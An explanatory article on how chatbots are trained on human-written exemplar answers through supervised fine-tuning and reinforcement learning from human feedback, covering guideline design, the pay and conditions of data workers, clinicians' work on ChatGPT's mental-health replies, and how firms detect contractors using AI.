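# Training chatbots on human-written exemplar answers: supervised imitation and reinforcement learning

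## What exemplar answers are and where they enter training

An exemplar answer is a response that a person writes to show how a chatbot should answer a given prompt, which is the text a user types in. Research papers mostly call it a demonstration. Companies that build chatbots pay for large numbers of these answers and train their models on them. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early and influential case, InstructGPT, a family of models that preceded ChatGPT. Hired workers wrote sample answers to customers' prompts and ranked answers that the models had produced. In an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted by beSpacific, the journalist Josh Dzieza reports that thousands of people did such work for ChatGPT and that Scale AI and Surge AI were among the firms that hired them.

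Training usually begins with the model imitating the exemplars. The model then writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both stages affect the tone, layout and content of the chatbot's answers.

### From continuing text to answering a question

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text produces a whole passage. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous body of web pages, books and code. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on chatbot training puts the usual amount at between 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens.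 A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

Nothing in pretraining rewards being useful to the person typing. Suppose a woman writes: "My landlord has kept my deposit. What should I do?" On the web, a line like that often opens a forum post, so a base model might simply write the rest of the post:

> I moved out five weeks ago and he won't answer my texts. Can he even do this? Has anyone here taken a landlord to court?

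A model that only continues text can produce a plausible continuation that doesn't help the user. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, reprint a real case from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the output was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* sets up the same contrast with two versions of one small model, Ministral 3 8B. When a user who feels overwhelmed at work asks what to do, the base version just continues the text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes the tendency to answer questions with more questions to training text that contains lists of questions. It also describes the simplest fix, which is to train on text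 in which one label precedes each question and another precedes its answer, so that the model learns to treat whatever follows the second label as a reply.

The contrast was sharper in 2022 than it is now. Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mix of text in the later part of pretraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also points out that outsiders cannot rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on the output of other language models. So a current base model may well answer the tenant in something like a chatbot's voice, but nobody chose that voice, and it may not appear every time.

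### The exemplar and the imitation stage

Here is what a hired writer might produce for the same prompt:

> I'd write to your landlord to ask for a list of what he kept the money for, and ask him to reply by a specific date. While you wait, you can look for your lease, proof that you paid the deposit, and any photos from the day you moved out. Many places set a deadline for returning deposits, and some let you claim extra if the landlord misses it, so your next step depends on where you live. If you tell me the state or country and the date you left, I can help you draft the letter.

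The writer made many decisions in those four sentences. The answer opens with something to do instead of sympathy, and it uses a plain paragraph instead of headings and bullet points. It gives no legal deadline, because the writer could not know which one applies, and it ends by asking for the missing fact. A model trained on thousands of answers like this one can pick up all of these habits, whether or not anyone meant to teach them.

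The model learns from exemplars during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the exemplar, given the prompt and the exemplar's earlier tokens. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, this is the same next-token training as in pretraining, on different text. It is called "supervised" because every prompt comes with a response that counts as the right one. The datasets often contain thousands of examples, so SFT takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI estimated that the whole InstructGPT procedure, including reinforcement learning, used under 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. The company concluded that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that the base model already had but that users found hard to bring out by prompting.

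One more term belongs here, because it links the two stages. A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. For a chatbot the situation is the prompt $x$ and the action is an entire answer $y$, so the model is itself a policy, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

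where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. SFT pushes this product up for the one answer that the writer supplied. It gives no direct information about any other answer, good or bad.

### An old problem with imitation

SFT is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Much of the field developed through work on robots and vehicles. Its most basic method, behaviour cloning, trains the machine to do what the expert did in each recorded situation, and SFT applies this method to text.

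The method has a weakness that Dean Pomerleau ran into in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive a van by watching a person drive. A competent driver stays close to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained almost no examples of how to steer back from the edge. Small errors took the van into positions the human driver had never been in, where the network was more likely to make further errors. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner is trained again with those cases added to the data.

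A chatbot can drift away from its training examples in much the same way. During SFT, the model predicts each word from text that a careful person wrote, but in use it must continue from its own words. If the model begins its reply to the tenant with "By law your landlord has 14 days," it has written something the exemplar writer would never have written without knowing where she lives. None of the exemplars therefore shows it that it should take the claim back. It will probably build on the mistake and tell her that the landlord is already in breach.

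### Scoring the model's own answers

In the reinforcement stage, the model writes the answers itself, so it also trains on situations that its own words create. Researchers call such answers on-policy data. Each answer receives a reward, a number that represents how good it is, and an update then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert stresses that this signal is coarser than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode and the reward usually covers the whole answer. The invented deadline in the tenant example lowers the answer's reward, but the number alone doesn't show which sentence was at fault.

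To supply the reward for reinforcement learning, people judge answers instead of writing exemplars, most often by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. For example, a worker sees two model-written replies to the tenant. One suggests a letter and asks where she lives, while the other states a 30-day limit and advises her to sue. The worker marks the first as better. Developers collect many such judgments and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning that uses these scores as the reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

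Comparisons are attractive because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Jurafsky and Martin observe that a person can have an opinion about an end result without knowing how to produce it, and Lambert makes the same point with poems, which are much easier to rank than to write well. This seems right for tone and layout but is less convincing for the law of deposits, where a worker who doesn't know the local deadline can't tell the real one from a made-up one and may prefer whichever reply is worded more confidently.

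Workers may also write a rubric, which is a list of separately checkable criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. For the tenant, the criteria might be that the answer advises her to ask in writing for an account of the deductions, mentions that the rules depend on location, states no deadline before the location is known, and asks where she lives. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, who runs the expert-hiring company Mercor, compares a rubric to an English professor's scheme for grading essays. He adds that the same expert may also write a desirable response, which is an exemplar.

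One person can do several of these jobs, which is part of why outsiders confuse them. Some of the advertisements that Gretel Kahn describes in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* are for producing "detailed top-tier original content", while others are for checking the accuracy and natural flow of what a chatbot has written. One of the journalists she interviewed, who worked on xAI's chatbot Grok, spent part of her time flagging unnatural phrasing and problems of tone, and called the job "being an editor of a robot." Flagging problems in a model's text can improve a chatbot without producing any exemplars.

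### What the reinforcement stage reads

In the classic sequence, the reinforcement stage does not reward the model for matching human-written answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that documents InstructGPT, describes three separate datasets. The imitation stage used about 13,000 training prompts with answers written by hired workers, whom the paper calls labelers. The reward model was trained on another 33,000 prompts, with labelers' rankings of model outputs. The reinforcement stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer and the reward model scored it.

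The exemplars played one small part in the scoring. Before reinforcement learning began, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scale so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. This shift added the same constant to every score, leaving the order of the answers and the gaps between them unchanged, so it gave no information about how the exemplars sounded.

Exemplars can still shape the finished chatbot in four ways. The simplest is to serve as the text the model imitates in SFT. People write a smaller share of that text than they used to. Lambert describes InstructGPT's imitation data as primarily human-written, whereas Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

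Exemplar answers also affect reinforcement learning, because it starts from the model that SFT produces. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that most of the later steps, including the collection of preference data, cannot go ahead until a model has a basic ability to follow instructions. In the tenant's case, a worker comparing two continuations of a forum post would have no useful answer to choose. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the SFT model by deducting more from the reward as the policy's answers become less probable under that model. If the exemplars always open with something to do, a reply that opens with a paragraph of sympathy is improbable under the SFT model, so the policy will make a habit of such openings only if they raise the reward enough to offset the deduction. The increase needed depends on a setting that the developers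 choose.

In InstructGPT, the exemplars also had some influence on the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues built it from the imitation model by removing the final layer and training it to output a score. Most of the answers their labelers ranked also came from models trained only with SFT. The exemplars had therefore already narrowed the range of answers, and labelers would seldom have seen a style that no exemplar writer used.

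InstructGPT did not use exemplars to score new answers, but developers can. One way is a reference-based reward, which scores a new answer by comparing it with the exemplar for the same prompt. People often mistakenly think the classic sequence works this way.

The remaining route uses the exemplar as a source of criteria. A person or another model works out what makes the answer to the tenant good and writes that down as a rubric, which is then used to score new answers that may share no wording with the original. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older, related idea from imitation learning, infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour and then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

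## Commissioning and writing the answers

A developer has to commission exemplars before training a model to imitate them or extracting criteria from them. The developer, or a data firm working for it, picks prompts, hires writers, gives them a guideline, collects their drafts and has other people review them. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because a hundred writers can repeat the same error thousands of times before anyone trains a model and notices it.

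### Choosing the prompts

Real users' prompts show what people want and how they ask for it. The tenant typed two short sentences and left out where she lived and when she moved out. A hired writer inventing a housing question is more likely to include those facts, as in "I rented a flat in Ohio until 1 June. When must my landlord return the deposit?" If every prompt is that complete, no exemplar will show the model when to ask for a missing fact.

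Real prompts can contain names, diagnoses and whole contracts, which the developer must strip out. A sample of recent traffic also probably under-represents the tasks that most need work, because people give up on requests that the current chatbot handles badly. A new product has no traffic at all. OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT because customers of its earlier models rarely typed instructions, so hired workers wrote almost nine in ten of the training prompts for the imitation stage. They based some of these on uses that customers had described when applying for access, which gave them realistic subjects without using anyone's private text.

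Writing prompts is easy. So many people wanted to do it for OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations for training chatbots, that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts would go forward. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 66,497 opening prompts, of which 52,159 were still waiting in the lottery without a reply. Because answers are scarcer than prompts, it makes sense to choose carefully which prompts to answer.

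One way to be selective is to pay only for prompts that the current model gets wrong. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) reports that firms call these "stumpers". Paying only for stumpers avoids spending money on experts for questions that the model already answers well, but stumpers get harder to find as the model improves. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four pieces of work a week but by late 2025 was lucky to manage one, because the model found the right papers on any obscure theory or language he asked about.

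A collection made only of questions that stump the model would also misrepresent what users ask. If every question about deposits has a hidden complication, the exemplars will be full of warnings and clarifying questions, and the model may add these to conversations that don't need them. A developer can avoid this by including ordinary prompts, some of which the model already handles.

### Choosing the writers

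Developers who want answers that are both accurate and clear can look for the rare person who has both expertise and writing skill, or pair a specialist with an editor. For example, a housing lawyer knows that the deadline for returning a deposit depends on where the property is. A good magazine writer may not know that, but will probably explain it more clearly.

Recruiters now advertise for both generalists and specialists. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) quotes an email from Mercor inviting him to join its network of "Generalist" experts, who write prompts and reference answers and grade model output. Mercor hires specialists primarily for their profession, but their job still involves a good deal of writing and editing. The Reuters Institute points out that AI companies are in effect hiring for editorial judgment about whether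 a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

Screening doesn't always test whether candidates can write suitable answers. According to a profile by Contrary Research, every Mercor candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which assesses technical depth, reasoning, communication and knowledge of the field. Candidates may retake it up to three times, and only some roles add a written exercise. Someone can talk well about tenancy law and still write to a worried tenant in a tone suited to opposing counsel. A paid trial in which candidates answer five or ten real prompts under the project's guideline would be a closer test of the job.

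A small team of writers is easier to train and sounds more consistent, but the model learns the team's habits. A large crowd doesn't necessarily fix this, because contributions are rarely even. OpenAssistant had more than 13,500 volunteers, yet Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of heavy users wrote a significant share of the data. Among the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A project can at least cap how many answers each person writes.

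### Writing the guideline

The guideline is where the developer decides how answers should read. It helps to put the rules for content, structure and tone in separate groups, because a draft can fail on one and pass on the others. Suppose a writer hands in this answer to the tenant:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this! Landlords like yours count on tenants giving up!
>
> **Your rights**
> - By law, he must return your deposit within 30 days!
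>
> **Next steps**
> - Send a demand letter!
> - Take him to small claims court!

Content comes first, since there is no point in polishing a sentence that has to go. The content rules might be to give no legal deadline without knowing the location, to make no claims about the motives of someone who isn't there, to put cheap steps before court, and to ask for any fact that would change the advice. A reviewer who applies those rules and leaves everything else alone gets this:

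> I'm so sorry you're going through this. You could ask him in writing what he deducted and why, and give him a date to reply by. It would also help to find your lease and your photos from the day you moved out. The deadline for returning a deposit depends on location, so which state or country was the home in, and when did you leave?

The advice is now sound, though the answer still looks like a leaflet. Suppose the structure rules are to open with the most useful step, to use headings and bullets only when the reader will need to look things up or tick them off, and to put any question at the end. The same sentences then run together in a new order:

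> I'm so sorry you're going through this. You could ask him in writing what he deducted and why, and give him a date to reply by. While you wait, it would help to find your lease and your photos from the day you moved out. The deadline for returning a deposit depends on the location, so which state or country was the home in, and when did you leave?

The sympathy now sits awkwardly in the middle, which makes it easier to see that it was doing very little. Tone rules finish the job. They might ask for the voice of a knowledgeable friend, with no exclamation marks, no orders barked at the reader, and no sympathy beyond what the message calls for:

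> I'd start by asking him in writing what he deducted and why, with a date to reply by. While you wait, you could look for your lease and your move-out photos. The deadline for returning a deposit depends on where the home was. Which state or country was it in, and when did you leave?

The last two steps changed none of the advice. A different developer could keep the content rules, choose warmer tone rules, and get an equally accurate answer that opens with a sentence of sympathy. Keeping the rules in separate groups also makes it easier to see how to fix a project that goes wrong. If reviewers keep correcting content, the project probably needs writers who know the subject better. If they mostly correct layout, a clearer rule or a couple of worked examples is probably enough.

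Adjectives leave most of these decisions open. OpenAssistant asked volunteers for replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and safety-aware, and a volunteer could reasonably have thought the first draft above met all five criteria. The project was more specific about risky requests. It asked volunteers to warn people about dangerous activities instead of refusing whole categories of questions, but to turn down requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. Kilcher and colleagues say the models they trained on the data were highly consistent with the guidelines, but they give no measurement, so this is little more than an encouraging impression.

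Rules without conditions can also make the exemplars too uniform. If a guideline requires every exemplar to end with a question, the chatbot may learn to end every reply with one, even when someone only asks for the boiling point of water. A conditional rule is safer, such as "end with a question if the user's reply would change your advice." A developer can spot the problem before training by reading through a list of the first and last sentences of a few hundred exemplars.

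### Drafting and reviewing

Writing a good answer takes much longer than writing a prompt. OpenAssistant's volunteers often had to do outside research before replying, although many said they enjoyed this task most. The paid tasks Dzieza describes took several hours each and included a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric.

OpenAssistant had volunteers review each other's messages. They flagged spam and breaches of the guidelines, and rated messages on five-point scales for quality, politeness and other traits. Writers earned some of their points only if other people later ranked their replies highly. Moderators used a leaderboard of the most criticised contributors, the "Trollboard", to decide where to look first.

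Kilcher and colleagues checked the results with Detoxify, a program that scores text for offensive content. The average score for sexually explicit content was 1.39% for the 3,422 deleted messages in the sample and 0.177% for the 71,359 that stayed, so the reviewers did remove offensive messages more often. But the low average among deleted messages means that most were deleted for other reasons, such as a factual error, bad grammar or a place in the conversation below another deleted message. The check doesn't measure how many confident mistakes remained, which matter more to the tenant than rude words.

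Reviewers need to know what kind of task they are judging. Argilla's *Curate an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning*, a tutorial for annotation software, takes 15,015 existing instructions and responses and has people check that each one is clear, concise and correct. Reviewers see the task category next to the text, because a good summary looks different from a good brainstorm. They also see any background passage that came with the instruction. Without it, they could judge whether a summary is well written but not whether it is accurate.

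A less noticeable failure occurs when one diligent reviewer rewrites every answer. The answers become consistent, but they now have the reviewer's habits instead of those of fifty writers. The reviewer can avoid this by sending answers back with a comment that names the broken rule, though this takes longer.

### Three public collections

Commercial exemplars are nearly always secret. Three public collections show what different kinds of writers produce.

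| Collection | Who wrote it | Size | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Robots | Skilled annotators | 10,000 prompts with answers | Ten categories, mostly single questions and answers |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers | 69,614 assistant messages, among 161,443 in all | Open conversation in 35 languages |
| Dolly | More than 5,000 employees of Databricks, a software company | About 15,000 prompts with answers | Open and closed questions, summaries, extraction, classification, brainstorming and creative writing |

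Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* lists 10,000 examples, including 4,560 requests to generate text, 1,240 open questions, 1,120 brainstorms and 850 chats, with smaller numbers for rewriting, summarising, coding and other tasks. Hugging Face modelled the collection on InstructGPT's, and the proportions are very close. Ouyang and colleagues reported that 45.6% of their customers' prompts asked for generated text, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were brainstorms. The mix is realistic, but it reflects what developers were trying out on OpenAI's models in the early 2020s. Only 350 of the examples involve coding, which seems far too few for a chatbot that people use today.

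OpenAssistant's size is a little misleading, because only 10,968 of its conversation trees are complete and 8,576 of its messages are synthetic. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) kept 22,079 distinct English prompts from the released files. OpenAssistant's most useful feature is its tree structure, in which several people can reply to the same message and others then rank the replies. This can show how differently two people would answer one question, which neither of the other collections was built to do.

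Databricks collected the Dolly dataset in March and April 2023 by running a contest among its employees. This was quick, and the company could release the result for commercial use. But employees of a software company know more about databases than about other subjects, such as tenancy law, and Databricks had not hired them for their writing ability.

### How firms organise the work in 2026

Projects now often commission a prompt and a rubric along with the exemplar. Dzieza describes a worker he calls Katya, a former freelance journalist who joined Mercor after losing much of her content marketing work to automation. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, then ideal answers to them, then rubrics, and other workers reviewed the results. On some projects, one person writes the rubric first and another then writes a "golden output" to satisfy it. Some also include a "reasoning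 trace", in which the writer explains each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

Whether the writer starts with the answer or the rubric probably affects the answer. Someone who writes the answer first can follow their professional instincts and work out the reasons afterwards, while someone who starts from a rubric will be tempted to tick every item, which may make the reply to the tenant longer and stiffer. Mercor's Brendan Foody argued in his Conversations with Tyler interview that AI labs need rubrics more than raw text, so the rubric may well be the part the client values most.

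Advertised pay varies widely. Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. By the autumn, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reported rates of $150 or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) described advertisements offering civil rights attorneys $400. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports $100 or more for specialised professionals.

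Mercor's figures suggest that people on its platform average only a few paid hours a week. According to Fortune, the company claims an average rate of $86 an hour and pays out about $2 million a day, enough for roughly 23,000 hours of work. It also says that around 30,000 people work on its platform each week. If it pays out that much seven days a week, each person averages about five and a half hours and less than $500 a week. This is a rough estimate based on the company's own publicity, and the $86 may be an average across listings rather than hours worked, but the result is consistent with workers' accounts.

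Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She later joined a nearly identical one that paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model, with no extra time. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by someone from the television industry, describes signing up for a project of 20 hours a week for two months. It ended without notice after two weeks at 10 hours a week, providing about 20 hours of work instead of more than 160. Mercor told Dzieza that this is project-based contract work, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

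Part of the cause is how developers buy data. Dzieza's industry sources describe a lab that finds its model weak in chemistry, orders a batch of chemistry data, and then stops the project while it checks whether the batch helped. The lab may come back with different instructions, order more, or move on to biology. Data firms keep surplus workers on call so that projects can restart quickly. Those workers are independent contractors and get no overtime or sick pay. In the six months before the article appeared, workers filed three class-action suits accusing Mercor of misclassifying them.

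These conditions affect the text as well as the writers. Writers usually don't know which company they are working for or what the chatbot is for, so they can't use that knowledge when the guideline doesn't cover a case. When one of Dzieza's interviewees, a television producer, asked his managers for guidance, they might reply with a picture of a dog and the words "Use your judgment." He also switched off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, for fear of losing the job for being slow. A manager looking at his records would conclude that the instructions took no time to read, and might not allow for reading time in the next deadline. Another worker asked chatbots for help after her target fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, which is a problem for anyone paying for human writing.

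Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. But managers and the company itself also describe the sudden stops, so that pattern is well supported. Nobody has published a comparison of exemplars from rushed and unrushed writers, so the size of the effect of rushing on quality is unknown.

### Clinicians and ChatGPT

Experts matter most where a bad answer can do serious harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an effort to improve replies to people who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, or who are becoming too attached to the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians from the company's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists helped over a few months. Each did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal responses to mental health prompts, analysing the model's responses,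 rating the safety of responses from different models, or giving general advice. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them wrote responses.

OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls "taxonomies", that describe the features of each kind of sensitive conversation and the model's ideal and undesired behaviour. Outside mental health experts reviewed the company's definitions and policies. OpenAI used the guides to teach the model and to evaluate it.

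Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. Compared with the older GPT-4o, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses on severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These are relative reductions, and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 39% drop could mean going from 50 undesired responses in a hundred to about 30, or from 10 to about 6.

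The comparison with GPT-4o does not show that clinician-written answers work, because OpenAI never explains how it used the ideal responses. It may have trained the model to imitate them, used them in scoring, or only had staff read them while drafting the taxonomies. GPT-4o is also a different, older model, so the comparison includes everything else that changed between the two. OpenAI also compares the updated model with the GPT-5 of August 2025, and estimates that undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% to 80%. This narrower comparison better isolates the effect of the update, but the update could have included many changes, and OpenAI measured the model against the same taxonomies it had used to teach it. To attribute the improvement to the exemplars, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model that differ only in whether the data included the clinicians' answers.

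The post is more informative about disagreement. When clinicians judged whether a response was desirable or undesirable, they reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If clinicians call half of all responses desirable, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa runs from 0.42 to 0.54. If they call 80% desirable, $p_e$ rises to 0.68 and kappa falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI doesn't publish the proportions, so the true value could be anywhere in that span or outside it. The company's own word for the reliability is "fair".

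These clinicians only rated answers. They would presumably have differed more if each had written one, because two people can approve of the same reply even if they would have written very different ones themselves.

### When experts disagree about the ideal answer

A single exemplar hides disagreement between experts. Suppose one housing adviser would have a tenant write to her landlord straight away, and another would send her to a free advice service before she puts anything in writing. If only one of them answers the prompt, the dataset contains one confident answer, and people using the dataset can't tell whether all advisers would agree with it or only half.

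So the developer has to look for disagreement deliberately. A cheap way is to give perhaps one prompt in ten to two or three writers who can't see each other's work, then compare what they decided rather than how they phrased it. Some differences come from a missing fact, as when one writer assumed the tenant lived in Texas and the other assumed Scotland. The exemplar answer should then ask the user for that fact. Other differences come from a gap in the guideline, which a new rule can close. The rest are real professional disagreements, which the developer can handle in a few ways.

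The most direct is to keep several exemplars for the same prompt and train on all of them. Say that a share $q$ of the advisers recommend the letter and the rest recommend the advice service, and that the model gives probability $p$ to recommending the letter. Ignoring differences in wording, the imitation stage minimises

$$-\left[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. If three advisers in four prefer the letter, a model that fits the data perfectly will recommend it three times out of four. For tone and phrasing this is fine, and it stops the chatbot from answering everyone in identical words. For advice it is a bad arrangement, because two tenants in the same position get different recommendations by chance.

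OpenAssistant collected several replies to each prompt, had volunteers rank them, and combined the rankings using a variant of Nicolaus Tideman's voting method. In its standard form, the method compares every pair of replies, accepts the result with the largest majority first, and works down, skipping any result that would contradict those already accepted. This gives an order even when three volunteers disagree in a circle, with one preferring A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. The order doesn't show how much the volunteers disagreed, so a developer who uses it should keep the vote counts. The project also released a model trained only on top-ranked conversations, but the comparison model was trained on other datasets as well, so it's unclear from their scores whether discarding the lower-ranked replies helped.

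Another option is adjudication, in which a senior expert reads the competing drafts and chooses one. This works well when the question has a right answer and one of the writers missed it. It works less well when both drafts are defensible, because the model is then trained on the adjudicator's personal preference. Adjudicators may also merge the drafts to please everyone, which leaves the tenant with too much in one answer: a letter, an advice service, a small claims form and two extra warnings. It is usually better to pick one draft, keep the other on file, and record the reason for the choice.

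Those written reasons can become a policy. After repeated disputes about letters and advice services, the developer can set a rule for writers to apply to all similar prompts. OpenAI did this for mental health with its taxonomies. A policy is consistent, outsiders can criticise it if the developer publishes it, and changing one rule is easier than finding every exemplar that reflects an old habit. Writing a policy takes the most work at the start and requires someone with the authority to decide.

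Clinicians who judge answers against a written policy will agree more often, partly because they have stopped using their own judgment. A rise in agreement from 75% to 95% would show that the policy is clear, but to find out whether it is good, the developer would still have to ask some clinicians who haven't read it to judge the answers.

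## Checking authorship and choosing between human and model writers

A chatbot can write an exemplar that follows every rule in the guideline. Someone who pastes the tenant's message and the guideline into ChatGPT will probably get a calm paragraph that suggests a letter and asks where she lives. A reviewer who checks only content, structure and tone will pass it, and the developer will have unknowingly paid a specialist's rate for text it could have generated itself. Some developers choose to train on model-written answers, often with good reason.

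### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

The technology news site 404 Media has published the most detailed account of how data firms police this. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said people had been fired for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing" that gets a contractor removed quickly, and said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

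Some contractors review other contractors' work, partly to catch AI use. They look for repetitive wording, suspiciously quick work, and punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many dashes. Their instructions tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The instructions ban GPTZero and other AI detectors as unreliable, and reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for translation. They also may not tell a suspected contractor which signs they noticed, because that would help people hide AI use.

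Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone whose misuse it confirms.

Much of the work described in the article is rating replies rather than writing them. On Project Lily, for example, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the replies. A contractor who used a chatbot for either task would not be putting a fake exemplar into the training data. The dismissals came from various projects and could have involved a rating, a comment or a whole answer. They are good evidence that contractors use AI and that firms punish it, but not of how many exemplars a chatbot wrote.

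A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about trying to sabotage training when rating model outputs, by choosing at random or picking the worst one. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. A test for machine-written text wouldn't catch this, because the contractor wrote nothing and used no AI.

### How often crowd workers use AI

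In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first estimate of AI use among crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online marketplaces. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise a medical abstract. The detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector on ChatGPT's summaries and on human ones from before ChatGPT existed. It correctly classified about 99% of test summaries of this kind.

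A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The newest figures come from Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026), who ran a survey about drones and privacy on both marketplaces in the summer of 2025 and recorded when people copied and pasted.

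| Date and marketplace | Task | Responses | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Mechanical Turk | Summarise a medical abstract | 46 | 33–46% |
| July 2023, Prolific | Summarise a medical abstract | 168 | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025, Prolific | Five-minute opinion survey | 50 | 8% |
| July–August 2025, Mechanical Turk | Five-minute opinion survey | 49 | 83.7% |

The drop on Prolific may reflect the difference in tasks rather than more honest workers. Summarising a dense abstract is tedious and a chatbot does it well, whereas most people can say what they think of drones without help. The gap between the two marketplaces in 2025 is more informative, because Xu and Malkin used the same survey and entry requirements on both. But about four in ten of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

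Writing exemplars differs from all of these tasks, so the crowd-work figures are a reason to check exemplars but can't be used to estimate how many are fake. A specialist earning $100 an hour has more to lose than someone paid a dollar for a summary, but the specialist's task also takes hours, and the worker mentioned earlier turned to chatbots when her time per task fell by more than half.

Experience seems to make researchers more likely to suspect or notice AI-written responses. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written responses from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-written responses, and the rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Most of the 44 excluded the responses they suspected, but 13.6% kept them without any special treatment. Nine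 of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

### Checking a written answer

Judging answers by their style works fairly well, at least for catching careless users. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study judged whether each answer looked machine-written, and 80% of the participants they suspected had also pasted text in a suspicious way or admitted using AI. But the raters did not suspect 11 participants who had shown at least one of those other signs, and suspected 6 who had shown neither. Nobody knows for certain whether the raters were right in these cases, because the researchers had no independent record of who wrote what.

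Speed alone is a poor clue to AI use. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look out for fast work, as did 28 of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but nothing suggested that suspected AI users were faster.

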